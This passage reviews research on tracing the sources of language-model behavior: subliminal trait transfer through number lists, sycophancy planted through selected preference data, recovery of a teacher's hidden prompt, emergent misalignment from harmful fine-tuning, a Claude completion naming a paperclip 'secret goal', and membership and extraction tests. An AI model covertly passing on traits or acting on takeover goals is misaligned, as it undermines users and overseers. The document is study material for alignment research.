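Several controls make it unlikely that the lists contain a readable clue. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues had other models inspect the data, and none could identify the trait. Shuffling the numbers within each answer eliminated the effect. Control students that Tang and colleagues trained on numbers from an unbiased model did not acquire the preference.

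Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when the two had been initialized independently. A simplified version of their theory shows why the starting point matters. Let the shared starting weights be $\theta_0$ and the owl-loving teacher's weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$. For a small $\Delta$, the teacher's output on a number prompt $x$ differs from the student's by about $J_x\Delta$, where $J_x$ records how the output responds to each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J_x^\top J_x \Delta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

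$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J_x^\top J_x \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student therefore moves toward the teacher or, at worst, neither toward nor away from it, whatever the prompt is about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its $J_x$ is different.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the signal depends on meaning. For example, a teacher model with a preference for cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. If such associations carried the preference, adding random noise to the model's weights should weaken the effect. But when they gave teacher and student the same noisy weights, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. This fits the idea that accidental quirks in the shared weights carry most of the signal.

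More recent results show that a shared starting point helps greatly but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues varied what teacher and student had in common, using small models for which every stage of pretraining is public. They counted the students that ended up more likely to name the target animal than every control student. All rows except the last are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

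| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

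The medians leave out the students that did not beat the controls, so the typical effect between unrelated models is smaller than the table suggests. If a developer trained its model on number lists from a rival's model, its model would probably acquire little of the rival model's preference for particular animals. The risk is much greater when a developer distills one version of its own model into another.

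Richer data transfers traits between models more easily. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter teacher to score 740,000 existing preference pairs by how much an instruction to be sycophantic raised the teacher's preference for the chosen answer. They kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs, and preference training on these made five different models more sycophantic. The teacher had written none of the text. When other researchers used the method, the text had looked unrelated to sycophancy.

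### Searching for the source of the owls

If a model's preference for owls came from a private file of numbers, an investigator who searched a public corpus with BM25 would not find the cause. The top results would be pages about owls, perhaps from birdwatching sites and children's stories. Even if the investigator obtained the file, searching it for the word "owl" would return nothing.

Influence scores don't depend on shared words, so they might do better. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using the number lists themselves as candidates. They tried several gradient-based methods on three models, with three animals for each model. EK-FAC was the most consistent method.

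Training Qwen2.5-3B on only the 10 percent of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest affected its love of dogs as much as training on the whole dataset. For a love of elephants, the ranking separated useful tokens from useless ones much less clearly. Scores for whole lists were less reliable than scores for single tokens, and with OLMo-3-7B they were close to worthless, except for dogs.

Divergence tokens were usually a better guide than EK-FAC. But to find them, the researchers had to create other versions of the teacher with preferences for different animals and see where the versions' numbers differed. An investigator who doesn't know which model was the teacher cannot do that.

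In all of these tests, the candidates included the data that had caused the preference. A proxy corpus would not contain the numbers, so a page about owls could get the highest score instead.

### Is subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA?

Most experiments on subliminal learning with open models use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA keeps the original weights $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction made of two narrow matrices:

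$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that the effect is a product of this method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the number lists using many ranks. The table shows how often the model named the target animal.

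| Animal | Before training | Rank 8 | Best rank | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.3% | 10.9% | 21.4% (rank 64) | 0.9% |
| Cat | 9.5% | 39.0% | 39.0% (rank 8) | 1.8% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 20.8% | 50.4% (rank 32) | 10.3% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 22.8% | 71.9% (rank 128) | 6.5% |

The effect rises and then falls as the rank increases, and Nief and colleagues report that it disappears with full fine-tuning. It also depends on the system prompt. The student that named owls 21.4 percent of the time with the default Qwen prompt, which it had during training, named them 1.0 percent of the time without a system prompt. An investigator who tested the model with the wrong prompt would conclude that it had no unusual tendency to name owls.

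This critique covers the part of the original study that used open models and animal preferences. Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so Nief and colleagues could not test those results. The service may also use LoRA, in which case the same explanation could apply.

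Other experiments suggest that the paper's title claims too much. Tang and colleagues produced the effect in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and the simplest standard training algorithm. Hu and colleagues trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into numbers, and got stronger effects than with the usual LoRA recipe, even in Llama 3 models that had shown little effect before. Hadley and Gultepe used LoRA with three times as many number lists and tuned the training settings for each model. They raised preferences for the target animal to almost 100 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, a model in which Nief and colleagues found almost no effect.

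Those settings may also explain part of the pattern with rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the best learning rate, the size of each training step, depends on the rank, so it searches for a suitable rate at every rank and for full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues list a single learning rate. Some of their weak results could come from a poorly chosen rate, although that would not explain why the system prompt matters so much.

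Subliminal learning therefore does not require LoRA, but the effect is fragile, so failing to find it in one setup is weak evidence that the data is harmless. The traits in the original study were also simple. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues say more research is needed to learn how complex traits might pass between models this way.

### Working out who the teacher was

Anthropic had account records, but an outsider would have to identify a teacher model from the text it generated. The best measured results are for a narrower problem, recovering the teacher's instructions from its data.

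Hu and colleagues start from the fact that, on average, no other system prompt predicts a teacher's answers better than the one it had. Their method, SALVE, searches for that prompt. It first adjusts 128 artificial tokens, which are lists of numbers with no corresponding words, until they help the original model predict the data. It then puts these tokens in place of the system prompt and asks the model to repeat its instructions in plain language. SALVE builds the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

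SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. An earlier method identified it in 7 of 20, and seven others never did. One of those seven used GPT-5.4-mini to read examples and propose prompts, and its failure again suggests that an ordinary reader can't detect the trait.

The 10 percent error rate is a rough estimate, since the 20 runs cover only four datasets and one model. SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers created the preference by altering the teacher's internal activations instead of giving it an instruction. It also often recovered the animal from lists that had failed to change a student's preference, so finding a trait in the training data doesn't show that the student learned it.

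SALVE needs the data the teacher wrote and a copy of the model that wrote it. A person who has only the student's answers could compare their wording, layout and refusals with those of several possible teachers, but would need to know how often unrelated models match by chance. If a test wrongly matches 5 percent of models that were not the teacher, and its errors are independent, checking 20 such models gives a 64 percent chance of at least one false match. Real errors would not be independent, because many developers train on the same public datasets, some of which Qwen and DeepSeek models wrote. Two models trained on the same dataset can both pick up the habits of the model that wrote it, even if neither learned from the other.

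Picking the most similar candidate is even riskier, because if the real teacher is another company's unreleased model, this method will probably pick a public model from the same family instead.

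## Whether private data creates a behavior or selects one learned from public text

People who search a proxy corpus can defend the practice by arguing that pretraining, which uses mostly web text, gives a model all the facts, skills, styles and characters it can produce. On this view, private examples, preference data and rewards come later and only select from that repertoire, so public text deserves the credit for a behavior even if private data brought it out.

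The argument is especially plausible for a model's personality. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people and fictional robots, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. The post collects much of the evidence for such a repertoire, though it isn't about proxy corpora. In one example, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's answer with an unfinished sentence about its secret goal, and the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips, which is common in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged that goal.

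They also cite studies of models' internal activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of text, such as sarcasm. One built for a base model usually still works on the post-trained version, which suggests that post-training reuses features from pretraining. But Marks and colleagues warn that features created during post-training may be harder to interpret, so researchers may mostly find the reused ones.

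### How much of the repertoire comes from the web

Web pages make up 76 percent of the Dolma 3 mix, so the claim about web text is true of Olmo 3. It is less certain for other models. For example, model-written text may make up about 40 percent of Arcee's training mix, and developers with closed data don't publish their proportions.

Developers can also add characters to the repertoire. Marks and colleagues recommend generating stories about AI systems that behave admirably and training on those stories before post-training. They say they have done this in a separate mid-training phase. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, in which pretraining on more descriptions of well-behaved AI systems made the assistant behave better, while more descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. Text used before post-training can therefore shape an assistant's character, but some of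 that text may be private.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. As evidence, they showed that 1,000 examples could make a pretrained model follow instructions well.

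Later work found that more post-training often helps a great deal. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance in math, coding and other skills kept improving with more fine-tuning examples. Post-training also made models better at using new knowledge, and they called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested a narrower version by changing only a model's output layer. This made the model safer and less toxic, but the model still did worse than the fully post-trained one on math and factual questions.

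The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because nobody had defined "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task when the program has access to the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

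Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P_\theta$ a program that can use those weights. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers report the shortest programs they could find.

On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2 percent. A program that small contains far too little information to teach a model arithmetic and English, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights.

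The same study suggests that post-training can make a model's existing performance much easier to reach and can also improve it. For Olmo 3 7B, the best score the researchers could reach was 1.1 percent with random weights and 67.6 percent after pretraining, but the higher score required a program of about 625 kilobytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little further difference. Post-training also raised the best score of another model, SmolLM3, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent. Part of both effects may come from the post-training data, which included training examples for the same test.

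These results support the idea of a repertoire, but the later data still matters. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely writing styles, so 545 bytes can determine thousands of such choices.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Whether later training only selects from the repertoire is easiest to study in math and coding, where a program can check each answer and reward the correct ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this kind of reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

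$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

In an invented example with only two problems, A and B, reinforcement learning makes the model much better at A but eliminates its small chance of solving B.

| Model | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2% | 2% | 2% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

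The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but the base model can solve more problems when each gets tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several Qwen and Llama models. On a math test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote.

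Even spurious rewards improve one Qwen math model, according to a summary of earlier work in *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026). Such rewards don't reliably indicate correctness and can hardly teach mathematics, so here too training probably brings out something the model already had.

Pass@k counts a correct answer as a success even when the model reached it through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted only attempts with both correct reasoning and a correct answer, and found that reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked some of their own results by hand. Of the 25 especially difficult GSM8K problems their base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. Lucky guesses therefore seem unlikely to explain the base model's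 success on GSM8K, though the check on harder competition problems covered only a few cases.

Some studies do find new abilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the ProRL project, which reported that prolonged reinforcement learning let a model solve problems its base version had failed even after many attempts. Shorter training may miss such gains because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains, a model earns no reward on a problem it never solves and so learns nothing from it.

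Experiments with controlled training data help explain the disagreement. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42 percent when the problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining. It produced no such gain when pretraining had already covered the problems or when they were much too hard. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used invented biographies to test whether models could combine facts from training with facts in the prompt. Models trained directly on the combined task scored 90 percent on familiar material and 18 percent on new material. Reinforcement learning closed this gap, but only if the model had first learned the two skills separately.

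Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate of each step to 95 percent, the model will solve it 36 percent of the time. The base model could already do every step, but a researcher who sampled it 1,000 times would almost certainly conclude that it could not solve the problem. Whether reinforcement learning has "added" an ability here depends on how many attempts the researcher allows. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly argues that the question is ill-posed unless one specifies what the base model can already do.

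The evidence therefore suggests that reinforcement learning does more than select solutions the base model already produces. It can build complete solutions that the base model would almost never produce, but it seems to need parts that the model has already learned. Distillation can add more than reinforcement learning does. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, often let models solve problems that their base versions could not.

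### Amplifying pretraining text that is not on the web

Even if reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model learned in pretraining, that material may not have been public web text. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew everything in the pretraining data. Most of the mixes combined documents containing mathematics and code with sets of math problems and solutions written by other models. Each set had a recognizable style:

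| Dataset | Size | Model that wrote the solutions | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million pairs | GPT-3.5 | Code |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million pairs | Mixtral 8x7B | Code |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million pairs | Llama 3.1 405B | Ordinary language |

After pretraining, the models answered questions in a mixture of these styles. Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, but the models soon wrote almost entirely in one style. One small model initially wrote 62 percent of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's style and 28 percent in TinyGSM's, but it soon switched to TinyGSM's. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with a similar mixture but switched to OpenMathInstruct1's style and became less accurate. When pretraining included all three datasets, the 150-million-parameter model switched to TinyGSM's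 code, while the 1-billion-parameter model shifted toward ordinary language.

In these experiments, reinforcement learning amplified behavior learned from a pretraining source, as the repertoire argument predicts, but another model had written that source. These three datasets are public, but a developer could keep similar ones private.

The web documents may still have contributed to the models' skill. Zhao and colleagues could track only the sources with a distinctive style, and a question prompts a model to write in the style of its question-and-answer data. But the documents were not essential, since a small model trained on TinyGSM alone also improved with reinforcement learning.

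Yue and colleagues used Qwen models for most of their math experiments. Zhao and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers have not disclosed the synthetic math and code in its pretraining data. Experiments on Qwen can therefore show that reinforcement learning brings out something learned in pretraining, but not that it came from the public web.

### What made it possible, frequent and the default

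The question "Where does this behavior come from?" combines three questions: what makes the behavior possible, what determines its frequency, and what makes it the default in a given context. A behavior is possible if some prompt can produce it in a practical number of attempts. Its frequency is how often it appears across all of a model's answers. It is the default in a context if the model usually does it there without being asked. Different training data can be responsible for each.

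Claude expressed the paperclip goal only after Marks and colleagues began the answer themselves, so a behavior can be possible without being the default. The default also depends heavily on context. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual dialogue format, the model treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file.

Researchers also tested how post-training changes how often a model produces a particular word. They wrote a message in which a user said they would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability problem if a coin landed heads and ask it to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the message, the model tended to give higher probability to the result that led to the task it preferred,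 while its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. Public text can explain why the model can produce both words, but not why post-training made one so much more likely.

The table applies the three questions to an invented model that often advises users to see a doctor.

| Question | What would change without the responsible data | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| What made the advice possible? | No practical prompt would produce it | Health pages on the web |
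| What made it frequent? | It would appear less often across all answers | Raters who preferred cautious answers |
| What made it the default for medical questions? | The model would usually leave it out unless the user asked | Private examples of medical conversations |

A researcher who credited the health pages would be right about the first question and wrong about the other two. The cases from earlier sections are similar. Folklore can explain why ChatGPT could mention goblins but not why it did so more often, and web pages contained "As an AI language model" long before fine-tuning taught OLMo 2 to describe itself that way.

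The repertoire argument therefore best explains what made a behavior possible. People usually look for a source because a behavior is unexpectedly frequent or appears when nobody asked for it, and the argument doesn't show that public text is responsible for either. Private data can also make a behavior possible, as when a model recites a long passage from an unpublished archive.

### Villains in web documents

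Vetter and colleagues tested whether public text that resembles a behavior can also produce it. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models gave misaligned answers to between 16.67 and 35 percent of open-ended test questions, while versions trained on good advice almost never did.

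The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active after the harmful training. They selected 25 to 39 candidates in each model and strengthened them one at a time in models trained on good advice. About a fifth of the candidates caused misaligned answers, while features chosen at random from the same pool almost never caused them. The strongest candidate, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on requests for an uncensored or evil assistant, and strengthening it raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62.08 percent. This is good evidence that the features can control the behavior, but it doesn't show what text created them.

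Vetter and colleagues looked for that text in their proxy corpus, one million web documents from Dolma 3 divided evenly among 24 topics. They ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. Many of the top documents were about villains, domination or harm presented as justified. Others had no common subject but shared a sarcastic or mocking tone. Blogs, opinion pieces and fan pages about fictional characters were especially common.

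If the search had found text that could cause the behavior, training on that text might reproduce it. For three of the features, the researchers selected 1,000 of the highest-ranked documents and had a model write a suitable user question for each. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed website clutter but kept the content and tone. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer inspired by each document. The researchers also ran both versions with random documents. The table shows the results for the two Gemma models, trained on 1,000 examples with the same learning rate.

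| Fine-tuning text | Gemma 2 9B, misaligned | Gemma 2 9B, incoherent | Gemma 3 27B, misaligned | Gemma 3 27B, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents, cleaned up | 2.29% | 73.33% | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Random documents | 3.75% | 66.25% | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Model-written pairs based on retrieved documents | 6.25% | 16.25% | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Model-written pairs based on random documents | 3.75% | 9.17% | 3.96% | 8.75% |

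Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 4.58 percent of the time, the highest rate from cleaned-up documents in any model, and almost a third of its answers were incoherent. Model-written pairs based on the same documents produced more than twice as many misaligned answers and far fewer incoherent ones. Pairs based on documents retrieved for Gemma 3 also raised Gemma 2's share of misaligned answers to 10.83 percent at a different learning rate, with 5 percent of answers incoherent.

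Model-written pairs based on retrieved documents caused more misalignment than pairs in the same format based on random documents, so the content of the documents mattered. Across the two Gemma models and two learning rates, 50 of 960 answers (5.2 percent) were misaligned with retrieved documents, compared with 45 of 1,920 (2.3 percent) with random ones. The pooled odds ratio was 2.32, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.53 to 3.51.

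This evidence is weaker than the interval suggests. All four comparisons showed a difference in the same direction, but only one was statistically significant on its own. Each training run was tested on just eight questions, with 30 or more answers to each, so the answers were not independent. Vetter and colleagues also scored the retrieved documents for harmful content before choosing which to use, and apparently did not screen the random ones this way. That screening may therefore explain as much of the difference as the feature ranking does.

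The form of the text seems to have mattered too, since the model-written answers provided something the web documents lacked. Both versions came with a user's question, so the question-and-answer layout alone can't explain the difference. It could come from organizing the answer as a direct reply, or from some quality of model-written prose. The experiment didn't separate these explanations, but testing human-written answers to the same questions would help.

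Incoherent answers complicate this comparison, because the researchers did not count them as misaligned. Among coherent answers only, the misalignment rates for Gemma 3 were about 6.7 percent with cleaned-up documents and 11.5 percent with model-written pairs. For Gemma 2, they were 8.6 and 7.5 percent, so the model-written pairs no longer produced more misalignment. But barely a quarter of Gemma 2's answers were coherent after training on the cleaned-up documents, so the 8.6 percent figure is unreliable.

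Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character learned in pretraining to the assistant's role, with the model-written pairs efficiently indicating which character to use. That would fit the repertoire argument. A model could learn how to write like a villain from stories about villains, then learn from the later pairs to do so when a user asks an ordinary question.

The experiment can't confirm the part about pretraining. Fine-tuning a finished assistant on 1,000 web documents disrupts the way it has learned to answer questions, which may be why so many answers were incoherent. A base model trained on the same documents among trillions of other tokens could learn villainous characters from them without that disruption. Neither the fine-tuning results nor the search results settle whether such documents helped create the features. A direct test would add or remove documents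 like these during pretraining or mid-training, which Vetter and colleagues say was beyond their computing budget.

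## Tests for a missing source

Suppose a company releases the weights of a chatbot and of its base version, but not the training data. When a user corrects the chatbot, it usually begins its reply with "Good catch!" A search of Dolma finds the phrase in many threads where programmers review each other's code. The chatbot may have picked up the habit from threads like these, from dialogues the company commissioned, or from raters who liked the phrase. The search results would look the same in each case, so an outsider needs other evidence.

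The table lists the main tests and roughly what they cost.

| Test | Who can run it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare base and post-trained versions | Anyone, if the developer released both | A few thousand answers from each version |
| Compare modes, languages or releases | Anyone who can use the product | A few thousand queries for each |
| Check dates | Anyone | Hours of searching web archives |
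| Train on the credited text and on random text | Anyone with a surrogate model and some GPUs | Several training runs of each kind |
| Test whether a text was in the training data | Usually someone who can see the model's token probabilities | Little for each text, but far more if the test needs a retrained model for comparison |
| Extract stored text | Anyone who can query the model | Many queries, plus a search index |
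| Infer the data mix from the tokenizer | Anyone, if the vocabulary is public | Little computation, plus samples of each kind of text |
| Infer the data mix from probabilities | Someone who can see token probabilities | A similar model with known training data |

### Comparing versions, modes and dates

If "Good catch!" appears in 40 percent of the chatbot's replies to corrections and 2 percent of the base version's, something introduced after the base version made the habit frequent. The tester has to write part of a dialogue for the base version to continue, and a poorly chosen dialogue could hide a habit the base version already has.

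The opposite result is harder to interpret, because a base model may have learned from much more than web pages. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which follows Olmo 3 through its training stages, notes that the data used before post-training includes instructions and reasoning traces. If the Olmo 3 base model said "Good catch!", it could have learned the phrase from that data. Ai2 also released the version from the end of pretraining, and testing it would help settle the question, but few developers release such a version.

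A comparison of training stages can also start too late to show where a weakness began. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how well Olmo 3 judges sources at four points in post-training. The model's score for noticing incoherent descriptions of methods rose from 0.44 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.61 at the end, while its score for noticing fabricated statistics stayed near zero. The later stages therefore didn't create the weakness with statistics, but it is unclear whether pretraining or fine-tuning did, because the comparison doesn't include the base model. Šekrst adds that such findings apply only to the systems studied, and that a leading assistant may have had far more post-training than OLMo.

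Without a base version, an outsider can look at where a behavior appears. Mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models were concentrated in one personality setting, which pointed to the training for that setting. Ordinary users can make similar comparisons by sending the same prompts in different modes or languages, or to successive releases. They need about 2,300 answers from each group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a habit that appears in 1 percent of answers from one that appears in 2 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level.

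A cluster narrows the search but doesn't identify the data. Hidden instructions in one mode may bring out a habit that the model learned elsewhere. A jump between releases may come from web text that stayed the same, if the company repeated programming forums more often in the newer training mix. A model can also carry a habit from one language to another, so English code reviews could still be the source even if the chatbot uses the Polish equivalent of "Good catch!" as often as the English phrase.

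Dates are easy to check and occasionally decisive. A page that first appeared after the company finished training the model can't be the source, unless the company had a private copy. A date before then proves much less, because almost every subject has older web text. Dates can also be misleading. A corpus may record when a crawler collected a page instead of when someone wrote it, and a model's published cutoff may describe its pretraining data while its post-training data is newer.

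### Training on the credited text

A researcher can test whether code reviews can teach the habit by fine-tuning a surrogate model on them. The result means little without a comparison run on random text in the same format, like the one in the experiment with villains in web documents. Both runs also need repeating, because results can differ between runs on the same data. *f-INE* (2025) defines a set of examples as influential only if leaving it out changes the result by more than the random variation between training runs.

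Suppose five runs on code reviews produce "Good catch!" in 4, 5, 6, 9 and 11 percent of replies, and five runs on random forum posts produce it in 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 percent. The averages are 7 and 5 percent, but the two sets overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

A clear difference would still show only that code reviews can produce the habit. For example, fine-tuning a model on pages about owls would probably make it mention owls more often, even if the original model's preference for owls came from lists of numbers.

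A corpus may still contain the source of a behavior even if removing the top-ranked documents barely changes that behavior. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues trained a small model on 1 billion tokens of web text and used influence scores to look for the source of its toxic output. Removing the top 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by 10 percent at most, because the document scores mixed the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead penalized about 2 percent of the tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Much of the cause was in the corpus, but ranking whole documents was not precise enough to isolate it.

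### Membership tests and extraction

The O'Reilly study had to compare older books with newer ones because nobody outside OpenAI knew which books were in the training data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided that problem by repeating the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B themselves, with new documents substituted for some of the original data. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair to insert. They compared the resulting model with Ai2's own, which had seen the same data in the same order apart from the substitutions.

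For each document $d$, they measured how much more probable the insertions had made it:

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{treated}}(d) - L_{\text{control}}(d)$$

Here $L$ is the average log-probability per token. For new documents that the model saw once, this kind of comparison gave an AUROC of 0.767. But with a single threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of held-out documents, it identified only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source raised this to 31.4 percent. No real outsider has such a perfect comparison model. Without any comparison model, the tests stayed within 0.07 of chance.

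Collections are much easier to test than single documents. With the perfect comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data. The test required 14 pairs with a model retrained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the checkpoint from before the mid-training stage. Repetition also helps, and the test identified most papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. A publisher with many works might therefore get a useful answer where a writer with one article could not, but the publisher would need similar texts that the developer certainly didn't use.

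The experiment also shows that a public text can look like training data when it is not. Papers from arXiv that Banaei and colleagues never inserted still became more probable, by 0.042 per token, apparently because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Inserting a paper added only 0.023 to that. If a developer trains on private code reviews, public code reviews may become more probable too, and a membership test could wrongly flag them as training data.

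Outsiders usually have to assemble their own comparison sets. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) suggests using new private documents, or public ones released after the model's cutoff, as texts the model has not seen. Wikipedia and similar sources can serve as texts it probably has seen. The two sets then differ in date as well as membership. Yin and colleagues tested a version of Olmo 3 on arXiv papers from its training data and on later ones. Their method, which trains the model to reconstruct the end of a text from its beginning, scored 92.4, where 50 is chance. A simple test based on probability scored 71.1, and another established test scored 37.4. A score that far below chance suggests that the older and newer papers differ in ways unrelated to membership, and those differences may also have raised the new method's score.

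All of these tests require a candidate text, so they can't find a source that nobody has thought of. Extraction can find such a source. A tester collects long passages from the model and looks for any that are missing from the proxy corpus. A missing passage that matches a real book or a private file is very strong evidence of hidden data. Such passages are hard to recognize, because a fluent paragraph with no match may simply be new.

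Barmina and colleagues gave three open models no prompt at all. In three of four combinations of model and corpus, the models reproduced at least about as much training text as when they continued the openings of training documents. Most of it was duplicated licenses, code and templates. This is an easy way to sample what a base model has stored, but it would rarely turn up a private document that the developer used only once.

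Even proof that the company trained on a particular code review wouldn't show that the review taught the chatbot to say "Good catch!"

### Estimating the data mix

A tokenizer's vocabulary contains clues about the text the developer used to build it, because the most frequent pairs merge first. Suppose that text is a mix of English prose and code, with an unknown share $c$ of code. The pair "th" occurs 30 times per 1,000 characters in prose and 6 times in code, while "()" never occurs in prose and occurs 20 times in code. If "th" merged before "()", it must have been more common in the mix:

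$$30(1-c) + 6c > 20c$$

Code therefore makes up less than 68 percent of the mix. If another pair occurs twice per 1,000 characters in prose and once in code, and it merged after "()", then by the same reasoning code makes up more than 9.5 percent. A vocabulary with many thousands of merges can narrow the range much further. Zhang, Wang and colleagues credit Hayase and colleagues with using vocabularies to estimate how much of this kind of mix comes from each source.

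The estimate divides the total among the kinds of text the researcher has samples of. If the developer also used a kind of text missing from the samples, its share goes to whatever resembles it, just as credit for a hidden document goes to the nearest public text.

The vocabulary may also reflect older or different data. GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 all use the same one, so it can't show how their training data differs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimated upper and lower limits as well as a middle value for the adult-site text in GPT-4o's vocabulary, because tokens at similar positions in a vocabulary can have quite different frequencies. They checked the method by adding such text to open datasets. Even if their estimate is right, it covers only the text used to build the vocabulary, not preference data or rewards.

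The model's own probabilities might give more current evidence. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the inserted documents made up only 0.135 percent of the tokens in that stage, but arXiv papers in general became about 4 percent more probable per token. A kind of text that a model predicts unusually well may therefore be a large part of its training data. But that result depended on comparing two models that were otherwise almost identical. Between models from different developers, differences in size and training methods would also affect the probabilities. Some kinds of text are easier to predict than others, so a high probability alone is weak evidence. Post-training changes the probabilities too, so the approach is better suited to base models.

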